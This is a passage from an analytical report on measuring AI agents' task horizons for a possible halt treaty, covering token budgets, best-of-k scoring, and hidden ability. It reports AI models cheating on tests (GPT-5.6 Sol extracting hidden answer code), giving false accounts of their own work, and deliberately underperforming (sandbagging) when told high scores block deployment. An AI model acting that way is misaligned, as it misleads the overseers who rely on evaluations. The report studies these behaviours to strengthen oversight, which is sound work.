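AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets. A minimum informative budget is the smallest token budget beyond which the range of tasks a model can solve no longer grows. That budget depends on the model and the tasks, so a treaty could prescribe the method for finding it, but any number of tokens the treaty named would soon be out of date.

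Finding that budget can become expensive for hard tasks. On AISI's cyber tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If the agent in the example above kept improving at its current rate, it would reach 53% at 500 million tokens and 63% at 5 billion. Testers cannot keep raising the budget indefinitely. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but if a treaty relied on such forecasts, testers would need to check them against some full-length runs.

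Costs so far have been modest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, a test of a thousand runs would cost about $10,000. With a limit of 1,000 steps, Irregular paid under $1 per run for easy challenges, up to $20 for most of the others, and nearly $100 for a few.

Longer tasks would raise the total. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests, one model used on the scale of a billion tokens in a run. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a run of that length would cost about $1,200, and six runs at each of 50 such tasks would cost $360,000. Newer models may cost more per token, but even several times that sum would be small for a company that trains frontier models.

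Falling prices may not make these tests cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI services of a given quality fell by about half in a year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

Irregular has proposed using cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to decide how much to spend. Cost per success is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI found this dip in its own data and suggests that testers use it to avoid overspending.

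Choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success makes sense for someone who wants work done cheaply, but it would be a poor stopping rule for a halt agreement. If runs capped at 10 million tokens cost $4 on average and succeed 20% of the time, and runs capped at 50 million cost $10 and succeed 35% of the time, each success costs $20 at the smaller budget and about $29 at the larger one. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would report a 20% success rate for an agent that can reach 35%. A developer whose agent is close to the threshold could defend that choice as economical.

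## Repeated attempts: one long run or the best of several

A tester with 50 million tokens for a task can put them all into one run or divide them among ten. The tester can also give every run the full 50 million, and can let the agent submit one answer per run or many. These choices can change the task horizon measured for the same model.

METR averages its six runs per task. Extra runs make that average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it, so running each task once does not by itself shorten the measured horizon. It does make the result noisier, and a developer could take advantage of the noise by repeating the whole test until it got a low result, unless the treaty required it to report every test.

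Extra runs are also no substitute for extra tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks made the average success rate look almost three times as precise as it was.

Best-of-k, usually written pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs solves it. An agent that passes two runs out of six gets full credit under best-of-six, but a third under METR's averaging. Resubmission gives the agent another chance within a single run, so it keeps its files and notes and can build on its earlier answer.

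### What best-of-k does to a horizon

Suppose each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so best-of-k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This equals one half when p = 1 − 2^(−1/k). An agent therefore needs a 12.9% chance of success per run to pass half its tasks under best-of-five, and a 6.7% chance under best-of-ten.

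Putting this value of p into METR's formula for the horizon at any success rate gives the best-of-k horizon:

h_k = h / (2^(1/k) − 1)^(1/b)

For an agent with a single-run horizon of two hours and a slope of b = 1, the horizon rises to about 13.5 hours at k = 5 and 28 hours at k = 10. With the flatter slope of b = 0.8, the corresponding horizons are about 22 and 54 hours. Going from two hours to 13.5 would take almost ten months at the current rate of progress.

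A tester could also require all k runs to succeed, a measure that Milletarì and Kundu call pass^k. Under the same assumptions, this shortens the horizon by the same factor that best-of-k lengthens it. The two-hour agent would have a horizon of 18 minutes if all five of its runs had to succeed.

### Why the real gain is smaller

These figures assume that an agent has the same chance of success on every task of a given length. As described earlier, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate on these tasks was about 50%, so the formula would predict 97% for best-of-five. But extra attempts do not help on tasks that the agent always fails, so best-of-k cannot rise much above two-thirds on tasks of this length.

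Results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, show the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had three runs to choose from for each bug. The average run succeeded 76.1% of the time, and at least one of the three succeeded on 84.4% of the bugs. If the runs had been independent and the bugs equally hard, at least one run would have succeeded on 98.6% of them.

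A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe how an agent's chances vary between tasks of the same length. Let the chances have mean p and variance v × p(1 − p). If v is 0, all tasks are equally hard and the formula above holds. If v is 1, the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, so extra attempts gain nothing. In between, the chance that all k runs fail is the product of

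(s(1 − p) + i) / (s + i)

for i from 0 to k − 1, where s = 1/v − 1.

METR assumed, rather than measured, v = 0.1 in one of its alternative curves. GPT-5's pattern of thirds implies a v of about 0.67, if the tasks with mixed results averaged 50%. The table shows the task length at which best-of-k reaches 50% for the two-hour agent with b = 1.

| Variation between tasks | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
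|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (v = 0) | 4.8 hours | 13.5 hours | 28 hours |
| METR's alternative curve (v = 0.1) | 4.5 hours | 10.9 hours | 18.9 hours |
| GPT-5's thirds (v = 0.67) | 2.8 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |

With GPT-5's pattern, five attempts roughly double the horizon. That is still worth about three and a half months of progress, but far less than the independent calculation suggests.

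The bottom row is based on little data. METR produced its GPT-5 figure before enlarging its task suite, and *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the data then had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Each third may therefore consist of five tasks or fewer. The row may also understate the gain, because an agent that fails six runs out of six may still have some chance of success. An agent with a 10% chance per run fails all six more than half the time, but would pass best-of-ten 65% of the time.

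Testers do not have to rely on an assumed distribution when they have several runs per task. If an agent passes c of n runs, the standard estimate of best-of-k for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that passes one run in six gets half credit under best-of-three, because half of all sets of three runs include the success. METR's six runs are therefore enough to estimate best-of-k for any k up to six at no extra cost. Testers must apply the formula to each task and then average, since applying it to the overall success rate would bring back the assumption that all tasks are equally hard.

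### Submitting again within one run

McFadyen and colleagues tested resubmission directly. An agent could submit up to 999 times per run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was right. In one condition, the agent was told whether each answer was right, and the run ended after the first right one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, the agent was invited to refine its answer or try a different approach. A separate model stopped runs in which the agent kept submitting much the same answer.

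The table gives the average gain across the six models from the first submission to the best level agents reached. HealthBench awards partial credit, so for this comparison the study counted scores above the median as passes.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
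| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |

Feedback significantly raised eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The large effect on Humanity's Last Exam came from long series of short guesses. The study had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, on which an agent could have tried each option in turn.

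Resubmission also affects time horizons. On TerminalBench, success rose from about 55% at the first submission to 65% after resubmission, averaged over the two conditions. If the odds of success improved by the same factor at every task length, an agent with b = 1 would have a horizon about 55% longer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the horizon would be about 80% longer.

The condition without feedback is more generous than it sounds, because the scorer accepts a correct answer from anywhere in the run. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in these runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, which a user relying on the final answer would have received.

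### One deep run or ten shallow ones

The same study compared one long run with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, for example, ten runs get a million each, and the task counts as solved if any of them succeeds. The table shows average success at each benchmark's full token budget.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Total budget at which ten runs overtook one |
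|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |

Fresh starts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an attempt needs few tokens. On the other three, the agent has to run code and build on earlier steps. There, ten runs outperformed one long run only near the top of the tested range, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress.

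Newer models seem to get more out of a long run. On all five benchmarks, they gained less from splitting the budget than older models did, though with six models per benchmark this trend is only suggestive. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, but the small sample makes that result uncertain. Opus 4.6 also did worse with short runs on TerminalBench.

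Splitting the token budget across runs hurts performance most on the long tasks that would decide whether a model had crossed a halt threshold. At the previous section's example rate of a million tokens per hour of human work, ten runs of 5 million tokens can each finish tasks of up to only five hours, while a single run with all 50 million can finish tasks of up to 50 hours. A developer could advertise ten attempts per task and still guarantee that the agent failed every task longer than five hours.

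### Whether the best run should count

The case for counting the best run is strongest when the user can reliably tell which attempts succeeded. Someone looking for a mathematical proof can run every attempt through a proof checker and keep the one that passes. An attacker breaking into a system will usually know when an attempt has worked. For such users, one success in ten attempts takes more compute than succeeding the first time but can be just as useful, so a horizon based on the average run understates what they can do.

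Best-of-k may also reveal ability that a developer could make more reliable with a little more training. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Training raised average single-run success by 4 to 15 percentage points across five business settings. At best-of-five the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at best-of-20 it had almost disappeared. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. If so, a developer that submitted an early version of its model would gain less under best-of-k than under an average. Milletarì and Kundu caution, however, that best-of-k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

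Without a checker, a user who runs an agent ten times cannot tell which result is right. A company that asks for a market analysis, for example, has no hidden scoring program to test it against. METR (2026) notes that some hard-to-verify tasks that demand reliability are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. For such tasks, even the average success rate across runs overstates how useful the agent is, and pass^k would be closer to measuring what the user needs.

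Automatic selectors fall between these two cases. Kwok and colleagues had a language model read two runs at a time and score each on a 20-point scale. Ordinary model judges gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons on TerminalBench. Their method uses the probability the model assigns to each possible score, so it can detect small differences. It repeats the scoring, applies several criteria and runs a tournament to find the best run.

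On SWE-bench Verified, the selected runs succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the average run and 84.4% for a perfect choice among the three. The selector therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between average and perfect. If it raised the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, it would lengthen the horizon of an agent with b = 1 by about 13%, compared with 70% for perfect selection.

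On TerminalBench, the selector reached 86.5%. A perfect choice from all the runs on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%, but those runs came from many agents, so the difference does not measure the selector's errors. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small pilot that a model-based selector could close much of the gap on some benchmarks. How much of the gap a selector closes therefore depends on the tasks, and it will probably change as models get better at judging work.

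### What a treaty would have to fix

A halt threshold in hours would need to state the number of attempts allowed, k, as well as the success rate. If negotiators chose eight hours from METR's published averages and inspectors then applied best-of-five, models would reach the threshold earlier than the negotiators intended. Either scoring rule could work if the parties set the threshold for that rule. Inspectors could also publish the horizon for every k from one to six, which would show how much of a low result came from inconsistency.

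The token budget should apply to each run, because a fixed total would let a tester make more attempts by shortening each one. Each run would need enough tokens for the longest tasks that matter to the threshold. Taking the best of six full-length runs per task would use no more tokens than METR's averaging, but ten runs would use two-thirds more.

The rule on feedback would need to specify how many answers the agent may submit and what it learns after each. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where outside checks already exist, such as running code or verifying a proof. A treaty could allow this feedback for those tasks and forbid it where an agent could succeed by guessing repeatedly from a short list of answers.

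The selection rule determines who picks the run that counts. A treaty using an automatic selector would have to name one and keep it up to date, and a party that wanted low readings could argue for keeping an old one. Letting the official scorer pick avoids this problem, and no selector could get a better result from the same runs.

The scorer's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly passes 2% of failed runs, an agent that can never do a task has an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. This problem was small in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, where the grader for Humanity's Last Exam passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers. It could be larger for software tasks on which agents have learned to trick the scoring program.

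McFadyen and colleagues used a stricter rule to count the tasks a model could solve at all. They required success in at least two runs, to exclude lucky passes. With ten runs, this rule would cut the false-pass rate in the example from 18% to under 2%. It would also deny the agent credit for some tasks it can solve. An agent with a real 10% chance of solving a task in each run would get credit 26% of the time instead of 65%.

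## Scoring and access: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, shortly before its release. Sol cheated so often that its measured horizon could be about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. No difference that METR or AISI had measured between scaffolds or token budgets was nearly as large.

### What OpenAI supplied and what METR ran

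*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) lists what OpenAI gave METR. METR had access to the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that OpenAI planned to release, and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

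Access to the raw reasoning affects scoring because it helps testers notice cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated monitors did substantially better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. A tester without that access would probably miss more cheating and count it as success.

METR began its usual measurement on the suite of 228 tasks. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

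### Three horizons from one set of runs

METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. Each treatment amounts to an assumption about what would have happened if Sol had worked honestly.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | All would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone like the remaining runs |
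| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | All would have succeeded |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule put Sol's time horizon roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured four months earlier. A developer could have cited the result as evidence that frontier capabilities had not advanced. Counting the cheating runs as successes makes the horizon about 24 times as long, a gain that would take more than 16 months at the current rate of progress.

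An agent may be more likely to cheat when it cannot find an honest solution. If so, the discarded runs would have failed more often than the rest had Sol not cheated, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about Sol's horizon, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

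A simplified example shows how a few long tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it passes 40% of its runs honestly, cheats in 30% and fails 30% without cheating. A curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, 28 hours if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 420 hours if cheating counts as success.

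The 420-hour figure is so high because the curve is nearly flat. The agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 at two hours and, if cheating counts as success, still 7 to 3 at 16 hours. The odds fall by less than half while the tasks become eight times longer, so the curve reaches even odds only far beyond the data. If the suite had ten 16-hour tasks with six runs each, the whole difference between 10 and 420 hours would come from how 18 runs were scored. METR's actual fit uses every task, so this example shows only the mechanism.

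The agent's 80% horizon stays at two hours under all three treatments. An 80% threshold would therefore be less sensitive to cheating that happens mainly on long tasks, though cheating on short tasks would still affect it.

Cheating affected the result much less in METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the horizon by 28%, from about three hours and 48 minutes to two hours and 45 minutes. Sol's horizon was near or beyond the end of the suite's range, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was well within it, and failures on longer tasks that involved no cheating helped to constrain the fitted curve.

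METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it scored them, and 270 hours is far outside the range the suite can reliably measure. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

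That conclusion is plausible, but a halt agreement could not rely on the same evidence. The developer would have a reason to supply low benchmark scores, and extrapolating a trend would miss a model that had jumped ahead of it.

### How a tester could encourage cheating

Marking cheating as failure is reasonable because an agent that extracts the answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it might still be able to do it. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats. A tester who wanted to report a short horizon could therefore choose wording that encouraged cheating and then mark every case as a failure.

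OpenAI found that Sol's misbehaviour, which included cheating on tasks, could become more pronounced when the prompt stressed persistence. The instruction not to give up early, which METR had suggested for Claude Code and Codex, could therefore help some runs succeed and lead Sol to cheat in others. An inspector would struggle to prove that the tester had chosen this wording in bad faith, because it might look like good practice.

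In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

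If cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded honestly, it affects the horizon in the same way as a missing tool. For the hypothetical agent with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of b = 1, cheating in 7% of runs at every task length would reduce the horizon to 6.9 hours, and cheating in 34% would reduce it to 2.6 hours. This is probably close to the worst case, since ordinary tasks offer fewer temptations to cheat and some of the cheating would occur in runs that would have failed anyway.

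The tester also decides what counts as cheating. METR disqualified runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only when the cheating was unambiguous. A stricter tester could have disqualified most of the 27 flagged runs, or written task rules that forbade ordinary ways of solving the problem.

Honest reviewers can make mistakes in the other direction. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the flags at first looked like errors by the automated grader, because the model had given a false account of its own code. Reviewers should therefore check what the agent did rather than rely on its explanation. A developer might also leave a model's tendency to cheat uncorrected because the cheating lowered its score, which comes close to deliberate underperformance.

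### Rules for a disputed result

How cheating is scored does not always affect whether a treaty would require a halt. All three of Sol's central estimates are above eight hours, so a treaty that applied an eight-hour threshold to central estimates would have required a halt whichever of the three it used. With a 40-hour threshold, the result would have depended on the scoring rule.

Testers could repair the faulty tasks and run them again. This is the only approach that produces new evidence about what the agent can do without cheating, and it would take fewer than 200 runs even if testers reran every task of eight hours or more six times. But a capable model may find another bug in the repaired version, and development might continue while the testers search for it. If a repair changes the work itself, the original human completion time may no longer apply, and METR had timed people on few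 of these long tasks.

Publishing the horizon under every treatment takes almost no extra work and prevents a tester from quietly choosing the lowest. But the parties would still have several numbers, and a halt threshold needs one. They could agree to use the highest, but then a fairly weak agent that found one bug shared by many long tasks could trigger a halt. Finding such a bug takes some skill, but it does not show that the agent can do a month's work.

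A treaty could also treat an unmeasurable result as crossing the threshold. The developer would then gain nothing from a confused test and would have a reason to help fix it. But a result can be unmeasurable because the test suite is poor or has too few hard tasks. METR's suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so under this rule a 40-hour threshold could have stopped development well before any model reached 40 hours. A rival government with influence over the tests could cause a halt by refusing to pay for longer tasks.

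These rules would work better in sequence. Testers would first calculate the horizon with cheating counted as failure and again with it counted as success. If both numbers fell on the same side of the threshold, the testers would accept that result. Otherwise, they would have a fixed period to repair and rerun the disputed tasks, and a result still in dispute at the end would count as a crossing. A tester who favoured a halt could work slowly during the repair period, so the developer would need a way to propose its own repairs and have someone independent judge them.

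### Why testers need a version without refusals

Refusals create a similar scoring problem, because a model that declines a task fails it even if it could have done it. OpenAI uses 80%, a baseline set by experts, as a warning level on its multiple-choice test of hands-on biology knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on this test when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 80%, so whether the model reached the warning level depended on how refusals were scored.

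METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, which are likely to trigger refusals. According to OpenAI, Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of previous models. They include classifiers that can intervene while the model is writing its answer. An inspector who tested only the public product might record a refusal or a blocked answer as a lack of ability.

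With a refusal-free version, the tester can measure what the model does on these tasks instead of guessing. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested both ordinary checkpoints of Sol and a railfree version, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It found that one or the other achieved the highest scores to date on several biology benchmarks. Changing a model to stop it refusing might also affect its other abilities, so a treaty should not assume that the railfree version is always stronger. Testers could instead measure both and count the higher horizon. METR did not publish separate horizons for Sol's two versions.

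### Confidentiality and OpenAI's right of review

METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

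METR called the evaluation "an excellent step forward", and it considers it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for sensitive technical details. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

That right would be a serious weakness in a halt agreement. Measuring a horizon before release requires access to a non-public model, so similar terms could let a developer block the result that would require it to stop. Developers also have some informal influence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have provided METR with model access and tokens. A company that disliked a result could withhold both from the next test.

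Anthropic agreed to somewhat different terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the conclusions against it. For a task horizon, the tester would need the right to publish, without the developer's approval, at least the horizon itself, the scoring rule and the share of runs with cheating.

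## Hidden ability: experiments with models trained to underperform

A better scaffold or a larger token budget helps an agent that is trying to do the task, but may do little for one that is holding back. If a strong model answers as a weaker one would, extra tokens and attempts mostly produce more work at the weaker model's level. Its capability curve could level off early, so evaluators could judge the budget adequate while much of the model's ability stayed hidden.

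### Three causes of a low score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, divide under-elicitation into ordinary failure, where testers put too little work into prompts, tools and training, and sandbagging, where the system deliberately underperforms. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, divide sandbagging by its origin. A developer may train or instruct a model to sandbag, or the model may do so because of goals it has learned.

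Under a halt agreement, a developer would have a motive for the first kind of sandbagging. The second kind needs no human intent and could mislead the developer as well as the inspector. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of much research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A halt threshold would create a similar penalty for high scores. However, the researchers gave the model both a goal and a reason to fail, so the experiment is weak evidence about what models do in ordinary tests.

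Sandbagging can also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may leave it complying on the surface but still performing badly.

Deliberate underperformance could make a measured horizon much shorter. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it held back. If the odds of success fell by the same factor at every task length, an agent with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of b = 1 would appear to have a horizon of 65 minutes. This 7.4-fold reduction is slightly larger than the gap AISI found between token budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million.

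### Password-locked models

Testers who fail to find an ability in a model usually cannot tell whether the model has it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

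The main tests covered programming problems, mathematics, explanations of faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The main method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on demonstrations of good answers. On the first three tasks, which required long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

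Demonstrations in one subject often recovered ability in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But recovery depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When these came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

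Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of making 640 attempts and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a right answer, so there was little to reinforce.

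This matters for long tasks because successes can be rare and runs expensive. If an agent that is holding back succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 has a 47% chance of including a success. If it succeeds once in 100,000, all 32,000 attempts have only a 27% chance of including one. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its cyber tests, those 32,000 attempts would cost $320,000. At $1,200 per run, the earlier estimate for a billion-token run, they would cost about $38 million, not counting the cost of training.

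These models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers had added the locks late, to existing models. Such locks may be unusually easy to remove. In a toy experiment, fine-tuning also recovered the ability of models locked from the start of training, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations.

### Later tests with harder models

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. According to a summary by Jang and colleagues, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. The study also included models whose internal representations the researchers had altered to make elicitation harder. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), on programming tasks these models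 resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

Niyigaba and colleagues retested both kinds of model in November 2026 and got a less clear-cut result. In each cell below, the first number is for a base model and the second for a version trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Accuracy, password-locked | Accuracy, altered representations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58%, 51% | 27%, 28% |
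| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57%, 50% | 61%, 25% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28%, 18% | 58%, 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39%, 21% | 55%, 34% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52%, 52% | 57%, 39% |

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four models, perhaps partly because there were so few examples. The study's main comparisons used four demonstrations of multiple-choice questions, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for that format.

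The last row is the study's own method, which adjusts attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. The researchers looked for heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads when the model held back, then trained small adjustments to those heads alone. This method needs access to the model's internals, as does the one in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did. That paper leaves open whether either result would carry over to sandbagging that arose naturally.

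Fine-tuning on a few examples is also erratic. In another test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to underperform on school science questions. Fine-tuning on four demonstrations brought its average accuracy to 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between trials. Sixteen brought it to 92%, with a standard deviation of one point. A tester who wanted a low result could fine-tune once on four examples and, if that trial failed, truthfully report that fine-tuning had not helped.

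Reinforcement learning looked less dependable in 2026 than in 2024. Jang and colleagues found that it doubled or tripled the scores of weakly locked programming models but largely failed on strongly locked ones. One model got worse at biology questions, although the training rewarded right answers. Supervised fine-tuning worked on all the models they tried it on. The biology model recovered fully after 10 training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights), and the strongly locked programming model after about 100. The programming model was trained on a smaller model's demonstrations, filtered to keep the good ones, so testers may not always need a stronger model to supply examples.

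### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing games

So far, researchers have begun these tests with models they knew were holding back. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, a red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tasks and three were harmless. It gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were sandbagging, then had to identify them and the tasks on which they underperformed.

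In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models, read their output and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

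That score understates how well training worked. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password, and the team correctly reversed its verdict on Cedar. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, and the team ran out of time before training it on one. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

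Other methods did much worse:

- Changing the prompt gave inconsistent gains, and raised some of the harmless models more than Cedar.
- Training the models not to refuse raised no scores and lowered many of them.
- Training on different tasks worked for Cedar, which held back broadly. One science demonstration raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. It did nothing for Oak.
- Adding random noise to the weights raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was holding back, and by 4% where it was not.
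- Classifiers that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity pointed correctly to Cedar, but false alarms on other models left the team unwilling to rely on them.

Training also improved some of the harmless models, by 10 points in one case, which made it hard to tell sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. Testers under a halt agreement would not always need to make that distinction. If the agreement's threshold applied to what a model can do after a modest amount of further training, they could count the higher score whatever the cause of the lower one, and proof of intent would matter only for penalties.

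But some of the higher score may reflect ability the model gained in training. Oak gained about 35 points from training and only 13 from its password, so the demonstration may have taught it the task as well as revealing what it already knew. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. Training tasks therefore need to resemble the test tasks without giving away their answers.

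### Does fine-tuning put a limit on hidden ability?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a low score after fine-tuning is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that holds back on the test will also hold back on the training tasks if they are similar enough. If the demonstrations are as good as the model's own best work, holding back makes its answers match them less well. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that mismatch, so it should remove the behaviour. If the score is still low after training, the model probably cannot do the task.

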